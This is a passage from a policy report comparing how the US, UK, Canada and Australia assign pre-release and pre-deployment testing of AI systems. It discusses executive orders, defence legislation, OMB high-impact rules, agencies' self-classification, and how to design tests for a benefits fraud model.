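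It has also become less clear who directs the centre. It lost one director within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press story, citing two former officials, described the reporting line as informal. Either way, the White House will probably have a say, along with NIST, in what the centre tests next year.

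### Models with hacking skills

In June 2026 the United States gave a large part of pre-release testing to its intelligence and security agencies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, concerns models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a three-step process.

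The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a threshold score for it. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that banks and power grid operators, for example, have time to fix their software.

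The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, who may receive the model well before the public does. Some reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The period is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for new models. Handing over a model is voluntary, but developers can't decline the designation. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A company may indeed never learn how the NSA scored its model, because the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". Still, the order attaches no penalty or restriction to the designation, and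 it asks officials to help agencies, local authorities and rural hospitals obtain covered models for cyber defence where appropriate.

So the "covered frontier model" label does not bar agencies from using a model, and a model without it has not thereby passed a test for use. The label also gives a benefit agency almost no information about how a model would handle claims.

NIST, the centre's parent, has only a consultative role under the order, through the Commerce Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, says the process could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets and does not settle which organisation does which part of the technical work.

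A further gap appeared in August, when the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Testing before release matters most for these models because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, whereas it can switch off a model that runs on its own servers.

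The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reported that an official would not tell reporters which metrics would apply, how the government would disclose results or when the programme would start, because these were still being negotiated with the companies. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The government has an obvious reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a list of hacking tasks would be useful to hackers, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules about who takes part and what happens to the results.

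The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all of these models. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving one for security tests. The NSA, which decides how dangerous a model is, may therefore also be a customer for it. Being a customer would give the agency practical knowledge of the models, but also a reason to stay on good terms with their developers.

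The testing programme cannot stop a release, but the government found another way to do so in June, when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini reports that this effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers. CAISI appears to have tested Mythos days before the controls took effect, but its findings seem to have had little influence. The United States government can therefore withdraw a model from everyone, but the body with that power is separate from the one that tests models.

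The central withdrawal also affected units that depended on the model. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. An intelligence agency can probably manage without one model for a few weeks, but a hospital might not, so a hospital's fallback has to cover a withdrawal that someone else orders.

The White House has asked developers to regulate themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation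 for safety and security standards. If that happens, the companies that build the models will write some of the standards for testing them. Agencies could still write their own standards for using the models, and would have more reason to do so.

### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

The Pentagon's arrangement resembles "centralised testing, decentralised execution" in its wording, but it centralises guidance rather than testing. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. The plan gives the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer a central role in writing guidance and policy, and assigns execution to the department's components, such as the military services and the defence agencies. The components find the staff and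 money themselves. In February 2026 the department counted 378 uses of AI.

The officer's position has weakened in one respect. Until August 2025 the post reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second most senior official, but it now comes under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The division that promotes responsible AI is also understaffed, with only three of its ten posts filled by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In November the office became the Super Intelligence Office, with the same mission.

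Congress has gone beyond guidance by requiring the defence department to set up a cross-functional team to assess AI models. The requirement is in Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team, and its members come from the military services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff, and the offices responsible for research, information technology and procurement. The legal archive AGORA has the text under the title *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

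The team has to write one assessment framework for the whole department. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, requirements for documenting how developers built a model, and a schedule for validating models. It must also set out procedures for using other federal agencies' assessments to meet the department's requirements, which could save the Pentagon from retesting a model that a civilian agency has already assessed. The depth of an assessment is to depend on the risk of the use, so the same model could need much more testing for planning strikes than for drafting letters.

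The Act creates a middle layer between the team and the units. The Secretary must designate "functional leads", organisations with expertise in a particular field and the ability to set assessment standards for it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer will be the functional lead for business systems. Other leads might cover intelligence or logistics. This is a sensible way to avoid uniform rules, because a medical unit and a targeting cell can follow the common framework with some different limits. But the leads could also disagree with the centre, and the Act does not specify who would settle the disagreement.

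The Act requires the Secretary to assess all "major" AI systems by the start of 2028. A major system has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports military operations or other departmental functions, and is connected to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious damage. The 500-user minimum is an odd way to select high-consequence AI, because it excludes a targeting tool with 40 expert users from compulsory assessment but could include a personnel system with 5,000. The framework will also cover smaller systems, but the Act sets no date for assessing them.

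Section 1533 leaves open who approves use cases. The team must develop "processes for the submission, review, and approval of use cases", and it can assign approval to the centre, the services or individual commanders. The section has no provision for withdrawing a system that later proves faulty.

| Deadline | What section 1533 requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The department establishes the cross-functional team |
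| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary designates the functional leads |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The department finishes assessing its major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | The Secretary names a successor to the team |
| 31 December 2030 | The team ceases to exist |

It is unclear whether the department formed the team by 1 June 2026. The Act requires a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each of the first four steps, but it does not require a public announcement. If the team finishes the framework on the last permitted day, the department will have only seven months to apply it to every major system.

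The department's own timetable for adopting AI is much faster. Its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. This is separate from the 30-day period in Executive Order 14409, which covers testers' access before release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. In a War on the Rocks commentary, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) approve of clearing away outdated rules but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May the department went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities.

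Their warning about the 30 days is persuasive. A month might be enough to compare a new version with an old one on an existing benchmark, but it is very little time to learn how a new model misleads its users. Kane and Chaudhry point out that operators who don't trust a system will work around it. The department will also have been adopting models at this speed for about 17 months by the time the framework is due.

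The board cannot waive the assessment of major systems, because the Act requires it. But the team's detailed procedures and parts of the department's testing manual may count as ordinary departmental rules, which the board could perhaps waive one by one. If Congress or the Secretary wants a test to be compulsory, the safest course is to put it in a statute or exempt it from the board's powers.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June 2026, follows the same direction as the strategy. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that it also requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate lawfully. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to check this and provides no money for it, yet requires agencies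 to deploy new models within a month. In terms of the five powers, the president has set a goal for the test standard and a deadline for approval, but has not said who runs the test.

The same defence act is more specific about intelligence agencies. Section 6603 calls for policies on AI testing standards for common uses, covering qualities including performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 6602 has officials identify AI systems that several intelligence agencies could reuse. The two provisions complement each other, because an agency can more easily accept another's system if both apply the same standard.

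Section 1532 of the act also bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, evaluation and some national security work. A central ban like this is easy to apply because units don't have to test a model to know whether they may use it. It suits cases where the objection is to the supplier and does not depend on local conditions.

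### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, like America's CAISI, tests frontier models and has no direct regulatory powers, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer reports that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

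Money is part of the explanation. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ mainly because the Associated Press counts only the centre's $10 million annual allocation, while Transformer adds half of a two-year government loan to reach $15 million. Both imply that the British institute receives between $80 million and $90 million a year.

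The comparison suggests that a tester can be influential without the power to compel, provided that developers give it access and officials read its reports. But this influence depends on goodwill, because the institute would have little to test if a developer stopped cooperating.

In Britain, testing for use is separate, and departments are responsible for it. The government's digital office supports a cross-government AI testing framework, which departments can adapt to their own systems. Each department sets its own limits, runs the tests and decides whether to deploy the system. This suits local differences well, but the results are comparable only where departments count errors in the same way.

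The Ministry of Defence has firmer rules. Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, was published in November 2024 and applies across the ministry and the armed forces. The main parts of the ministry appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and the teams that develop or buy a system must assemble the evidence that it is safe, lawful and ethically acceptable. Unlike the AI Security Institute, which runs tests but has no power to compel, the centre of the ministry can compel units because they belong to a single organisation with a chain of command. It mostly uses this power to make units produce evidence, and does not run one test for all of them.

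### Canada and Australia

Canada centralises some approvals. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments. It covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions about people or businesses, which would include the fraud model if Canadian officials used it to decide which claims to delay.

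Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The level determines how much outside review the system needs and how much people must be involved in its decisions. The department tests its data for unintended bias before launch and monitors the results afterwards. Under the directive as amended in 2023, the department's most senior official must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board must approve one at the fourth.

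The Treasury Board decides on evidence that the department has gathered and comments from outside reviewers, without testing the system itself. This is a weakness if the department badly wants the system, because the officials who want it also answer the questionnaire. But a central decision makes sense for the few systems that could do grave or irreversible harm, and ministers have to take responsibility for it.

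Australia leaves more to its agencies. A policy from its Digital Transformation Agency took effect in September 2024 and required each agency to name an official accountable for AI and to publish a statement about how it uses AI. That official also had to tell the Digital Transformation Agency about any new high-risk use. A December 2025 revision added impact assessments for individual uses. The policy does not apply to defence or the intelligence agencies.

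The Australian centre can require an agency to assess and report, but it doesn't test the system or approve it. An agency that found a fault in a shared model would have to withdraw the model on its own and find another way to warn the other agencies. With a register of high-risk uses, the centre would at least know whom to call. Canada's arrangement protects better against a reckless department, but Australia's is cheaper and quicker, and is probably adequate where agencies have good testers of their own.

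None of these arrangements gives the body that runs central tests the power to withdraw a faulty system from every unit. In the table, "centre" means whichever central body sets the rules or runs the programme.

| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Runs the test | Approves | Operates | Withdraws | Can the centre compel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies, testing for use | White House budget office sets the duty; CAISSI and GSA offer methods | Agencies, with help from CAISSI and GSA | Agencies | Agencies, some through USAi | Agencies; in effect GSA for models on USAi | The budget office can; CAISSI cannot |
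| US pre-release testing | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency for hacking ability; CAISSI for its own evaluations | Security agencies and CAISSI | Developer decides on release | Developer | Developer; Commerce Department through export controls | It can designate a model, but not demand access under Order 14409 |
| Pentagon under section 1533 | Cross-functional team and functional leads | Department assesses major systems; division of other tests still open | Process for the team to design | Components and units | Section 1533 does not specify | Yes, though a board can waive non-statutory rules |
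| British civil departments | Shared framework that departments may adapt | Departments; AI Security Institute tests frontier models | Departments | Departments | Departments | No |
| British Ministry of Defence | Ministry | Teams responsible for each system | Officials within the ministry | Military and civilian units | Ministry and units | Yes |
| Canada | Treasury Board | Departments, with outside review at higher levels | Senior official at level three; Treasury Board at level four | Departments | Departments | Yes |
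| Australia | Digital Transformation Agency sets the policy | Agencies | Agencies | Agencies | Agencies | It can require assessment and reporting |

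## Deciding which AI uses must be tested

Central testing protects people only from faults in the systems that officials choose to test. Suppose agencies have 100 AI uses with a serious defect, and officials classify 60 of them as needing testing. A test that catches 95% of defects will find 57. Improving the test to catch 99% would raise the total to about 59, while keeping the original test and correctly classifying 80 of the uses would raise it to 76.

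Officials have to sort uses rather than models, because the same model can have both trivial and grave uses. To judge a use's consequences, they ask what would happen to people if the output were wrong and how hard that would be to put right. The test itself measures how often the output is wrong.

### Lists, points and rules

The simplest method is for a central body to list the purposes it considers dangerous. Agencies must then test any use on the list unless somebody shows that it doesn't belong there. An official can check a list in minutes. But a list treats serious and trivial uses of the same kind alike, so it needs a procedure for exceptions, and agencies that want to avoid testing will try that procedure first.

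Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment gives each system a risk score. Officials answer questions about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the algorithm, and each answer can add points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at level one, and each further 25% raises it by a level. A second set of questions covers precautions, such as consultation and checks for bias, and if a department earns at least 80% of the points for these, its risk score is cut by 15%. A system that scored 55% would then drop from level three to level two and would no longer need approval from the department's most senior official.

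The questionnaire makes officials consider issues a list would not raise, and it separates moderate risks from severe ones. However, adding up points allows several reassuring answers to offset an alarming one. The reduction also depends on the department's own account of precautions it may not have tried yet.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes assigning AI uses to tiers by rules rather than by a total score. Officials rate the possible harm and the breadth of exposure from 1 to 4 each. They also rate the controls, from those that only exist to those that an independent party has shown to work. The first rule that fits decides the tier. A use that could cause serious harm goes in the top tier if its controls are unmeasured, and in the second if they are verified and the evidence is current. A use that could cause moderate harm normally goes in the third tier, but moves up to the second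 if exposure is broad and the controls or evidence are weak.

Srivastava, an independent researcher, designed these tiers to set how closely an organisation monitors a system, so using them to choose what to test is an adaptation. Nobody has yet checked whether they work in practice. R-BED's most useful idea is that a safeguard never lowers a system's consequence class. A system that could cause somebody to lose their home stays in a high class however good the appeals process is, and the agency has to produce evidence that it works.

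### The American memorandum

The United States uses a list to decide which uses of AI must be tested. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, sets out the rules. It is a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its rules on high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI inside national security systems.

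Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. A use can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision.

Fifteen categories of use are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, traffic control, police tracking of vehicles, and hiring. The public benefits category explicitly covers fraud detection, so the fraud model shared by the ten agencies is on the list.

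An agency can take a listed use out of the category without outside approval. An "appropriate agency official" writes down why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time. The chief AI officer must give the document to OMB on request, and the agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons.

If the use stays in the category, the agency must follow seven minimum practices. The first is testing before deployment. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. An agency that cannot see the model's code or data may query the model and observe its answers, or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. Sending data to the vendor is risky because the vendor is then evaluating its own model.

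The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the AI with the existing process, examines the data and describes possible effects on the public. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The other practices are training for operators, human oversight, appeals, feedback from users and the public, and continued monitoring. An agency that cannot comply must safely stop using the AI.

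The duty to test is therefore set centrally, but each agency decides which of its AI uses must be tested and does the testing itself. M-25-21 sets no error limit, sample size or required measure, so it is not a full test standard. One benefit agency could accept two wrong flags in a hundred and another could accept ten, and both would comply.

Agencies also decide their own waivers. The chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. But the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Some agencies add their own check. At the General Services Administration (GSA), for example, waiver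 requests also go to a board of senior officials, according to Langevin (2026) in *Who Governs Government AI?*.

The Department of Homeland Security has moved in the other direction. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer can waive the department's own additional rules but not M-25-21.

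OMB learns fairly little about the tests. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies list their AI uses in an annual inventory and answer further questions about high-impact uses that are fully deployed. One of these is a multiple-choice question about whether the agency tested the system before deployment, but none covers the error rate it found. The Pentagon does not have to submit an inventory, but it must report waivers.

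### Sorting the fraud flag

Suppose a flag in the ten-agency example suspends payment until an investigator clears the claim. At the first agency, the model flagged 590 of 10,000 claims, 190 of them honest. If the investigators review 20 claims each working day, the last claimant waits about six weeks for money they may need for rent. This is high-impact AI under M-25-21, because the score suspends payment before anyone exercises judgement.

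In the other version, payments continue and the score only sets the order in which investigators open the files. The use is still on the list, but an official could argue that the investigator's reading of the file is the real basis for any decision. That argument is reasonable if investigators eventually read all 10,000 files, but much less so if they have time for only 590, because the score then determines who is investigated at all.

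A system described as a "queue" can also, in effect, suspend payments. If the agency pays new claims only after an investigator has opened the file, a claimant at the back of the queue goes without money until then. An official in another department could easily miss this.

Canada's directive would cover both versions, but might put them at different levels. The suspension would probably reach level three if it could lead to eviction, because eviction is hard to reverse. The queue might stay at level one or two.

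R-BED would arguably put both versions in the same consequence class, because an investigator who reads the file is a control, and controls do not lower the class. If the investigator trusts a wrong flag, an honest claimant still loses the money. The queue would move from the top tier to the second only if the agency had good evidence that investigators catch wrong flags.

Another weakness of M-25-21 is that agencies sharing a model each classify their own use. Seven of the ten might test the model while three decide they don't need to, even if all ten use it in the same way. No agency has to consider that a fault could affect all ten at once. R-BED's exposure rating at least prompts raters to consider this, provided that someone rates all the agencies together.

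### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place. The government-wide inventory for 2025 listed 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Another 110 were presumed high-impact, but agencies determined that they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

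For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Veterans Affairs, which had the most work to do, appears to have finished it. The department completed the risk sections for 90 deployed high-impact uses and either retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department also reported full compliance, but it had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

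Other claims of compliance were weaker. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact use, and its entries for the other two gave no information about appeals. GSA reported that it had not had to stop any use, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

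The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI records system as not high-impact. The agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement. The Energy Department did the same for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. These are general office tools, so the new label may well be right.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's failure to do either mattered most because of how it uses AI. As of January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records, since the previous May but had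 not finished the app's impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in late July, almost four months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing risk sections but had also downgraded several systems. The department said it downgraded a visa database because officers used it only as an advanced search tool. It gave no reason for downgrading a Customs and Border Protection tool that checks travellers' identities, and it deleted that tool's risk information. It also raised the classification of one system, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool, so reclassification does not always reduce scrutiny.

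ICE moved its licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to a pilot. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, but the memo sets no numerical limit for either. Agencies must still apply the practices to a pilot "where practicable". Even so, ICE removed the tool's risk information, previously listed as "in-progress", from the inventory.

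| Way out of the minimum practices | Who decides | Main condition | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a listed use is not high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer | Written reasons | Customs and Border Protection's traveller identity tool |
| Calling the use a pilot | Chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration | ICE's licence plate tool |
| Waiving a practice | Chief AI officer | Written risk assessment, yearly certification, report to OMB | A document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory |
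| Retiring the system | The agency | None | ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond |

The Los Alamos waiver, which removed the independent review, is the only one that FedScoop described in April. The Energy Department did not class that tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. There seems to be no published government-wide total of waivers, but they are clearly much rarer than the 110 determinations. The rules may explain the difference, because they give an agency that wants to avoid testing little reason to ask for a waiver. A waiver removes only the practices it names and must be certified every year, while a determination removes all seven and has no expiry date.

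### Hiring and the "principal basis"

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged agencies to use determinations for AI in hiring. In its blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complained that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard, while hiring took 87 days on average. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) explains how the office interprets M-25-21. The advice does not bind agencies, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

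Kupor considers four groups of uses generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring. The second group, which is the contentious one, includes AI that screens résumés and summarises candidates. An appendix applies the same reasoning to AI that scores and ranks them.

The reasoning is that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion from it, that review justifies the decision, not the AI's output. Kupor requires that the official be able to trace each score to the hiring criteria and the applicant's own answers. If officials in practice approve the AI's recommendations without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, regardless of its written procedures.

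In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but pointed out that a tool can strongly influence a decision without counting as its principal basis. The wording of M-25-21 supports his concern. It refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and the AI's score may still be one of them when an official reviews the decision.

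A test with real staff is the best way to find out whether officials really check the AI's work. Under Kupor's approach, however, an agency can assume that they do, classify the use as not high-impact on that basis, and so avoid having to run the test that might have shown otherwise. His memorandum does call for sampling and quality checks on some screening tools, which would catch part of the problem if agencies carry them out.

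An agency could settle this cheaply by planting wrong recommendations among real files and counting how many the officials catch. According to Srivastava, if they catch all of 29 planted errors, the agency can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

### Whether agencies should sort their own uses

Critics of self-classification often point to the Department of Health and Human Services. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the department classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, while Homeland Security classed 23%, Justice 36% and Veterans Affairs 59%. Such criticism predates M-25-21. Just Security accused Homeland Security of interpreting the previous administration's standard too narrowly, and in 2024 GAO found that Homeland Security did not verify whether it had described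 its AI uses correctly.

The counterargument is that only the agency knows how it uses a system. Langevin accepts that agencies need room to judge their own risks, because an error in a clinic does different harm from an error in a benefits office. Differences between agencies in the percentage of AI uses that are high-impact also prove little by themselves. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while NASA, which had one high-impact use out of 425, told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research.

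Cases where the label changes but the use seems to stay the same are more revealing. In 2024, Health and Human Services listed a tool that would help staff work through reports about the safety of children released from the department's care, and recommend which reports to read first. It classed the tool as safety-impacting, the earlier equivalent of high-impact. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool for the same reports but doesn't mention priorities, and the department classed it as not high-impact. The inventory doesn't show whether the department removed the ranking or only rewrote the description. If it removed the ranking, the new label may be correct. If it didn't, the tool could still put a report about a child in danger at the bottom of the queue.

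Homeland Security's figures are also hard to explain by local knowledge alone. In January it had 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that it had presumed were high-impact but decided were not. Some of those decisions must be right, since the list of presumed high-impact uses is deliberately broad. But an agency that removes almost half of such uses from the testing requirement should have to persuade someone outside the agency that its decisions are right.

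Agencies have the facts about their AI uses, but the critics are right that agencies should not decide their own exemptions. A government can have the agency describe the use and have an outside body, such as the central testing authority or OMB, decide whether the description justifies an exemption. The work would be modest. If each of the 110 determinations took a day to review, one person could finish them in about half a year.

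Agencies should remain free to move a use into the high-impact category without asking anyone, because doing so by mistake wastes only time and money. They should need an outside body's consent to move a listed use out, and the testing requirement should apply until that body agrees. The same rules should apply to moving a deployed system back to a pilot. If a use depends on human review, the outside body should, before agreeing, ask for results from tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors.

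This would give agencies a reason not to admit that a use is on the list. Health and Human Services, for instance, plans to have AI make "the first cut" at scoring essays for nursing scholarships, and did not list the tool as even presumed high-impact. The outside body should therefore also check a random sample of the uses that agencies call low-risk, and ask the staff involved what they do with the AI's answers.

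## Designing and running the central test

Once officials decide that a use needs testing, the central tester has to replace a vague claim, such as "the fraud model is accurate", with one that a test could refute.

### The claim and the pass mark

A testable claim specifies the system, the task, the conditions and the measure. For the fraud model, the claim might be that version 3, with a flagging threshold of 0.8, wrongly flags fewer than 2% of the honest claims filed online with the ten agencies. If the claim is vaguer, the tester can pick a favourable interpretation after seeing the results.

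*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to start from the purpose of the test. They should then define exactly what they intend to measure, note what they are leaving out, and justify their choice of tasks. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Testers can easily neglect to justify their tasks. For example, a set of questions about benefit law measures knowledge of the law, which is different from the ability to spot a false claim.

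Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can make a bad system look good. In the earlier example of two agencies, the model's accuracy is 97.1% at the first, where 5% of claims are fraudulent, and 97.9% at the second, where only 0.5% are. Yet five out of six people it flags at the second agency are honest. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99.5% accurate there.

Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, which is 80% at both agencies. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, which is 68% at the first agency and 17% at the second. If the agencies' claims are similar enough, a central tester can measure recall and the share of honest claims wrongly flagged once for all agencies. Precision also depends on how common fraud is, so each agency has to calculate it from the central results and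 its own fraud rate.

The pass mark should depend on what each kind of error costs. In the earlier example, catching a fraudulent claim was worth $1,000 and investigating an honest claimant cost $300. At those values, using the model is worthwhile only if at least 23% of its flags are right. At the second agency only 17% were right, which is too few. Because costs differ between agencies, the central tester can report error rates at several thresholds and let each agency decide whether the model is good enough at any of them.

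Sometimes a comparison with current practice makes a better pass mark than a fixed number. If investigators working without the model wrongly suspect 4% of honest claimants and the model brings this down to 3%, rejecting it for missing a 2% target would keep the worse process in place. Whichever kind of pass mark the officials choose, they should write it down before anyone sees a score.

### Four sets of data

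The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It also covers "live fire" testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do. Its detailed procedure for building test data divides the data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers have it? | Example for the fraud model |
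|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes | Claims from 2022 to 2024 |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | Yes | Other claims from the same years |
| Test | Measuring the abilities and limits of the finished model | Yes, and the testers have it too | A further sample from the same years |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operation | No | Claims from 2025, including damaged and unusual ones |

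The independent test set matters most to a central tester. It must share no items with the other three sets, represent operational conditions, and include situations that the training data lack. Developers can see the ordinary test set, so even honest developers will fit a model to those particular cases if they keep adjusting it until its score rises.

The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. Near copies of the training claims would make the fraud model look better than it is, while claims that no agency ever receives would reveal little about its everyday performance.

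The fraud model is also difficult to test because the tester has to know which past claims were honest. If the test set contains only claims that investigators once chose to open, it leaves out the honest people who never looked suspicious and reproduces any prejudice that guided the investigators. A better set would consist of claims that the agencies pick at random and investigate fully. These investigations are expensive and inconvenience some honest claimants, which is a good reason to do them once and share the results.

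A random sample may contain few people who have moved house twice in a year, so it could miss the defect in the earlier example. Testers can look for such defects by copying 500 honest claims, changing only the number of moves in each copy and comparing the scores. The Department of Defense manual also mentions combinatorial testing, a way to find faults that appear only when certain inputs occur together. Trying every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions would take more than a million claims, but as few as eight well-chosen claims can cover every combination of answers to any two of the questions. Testers should score artificial cases like these separately, because they show how the model handles unusual claims but not how often such claims will occur.

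### The manual's division of work

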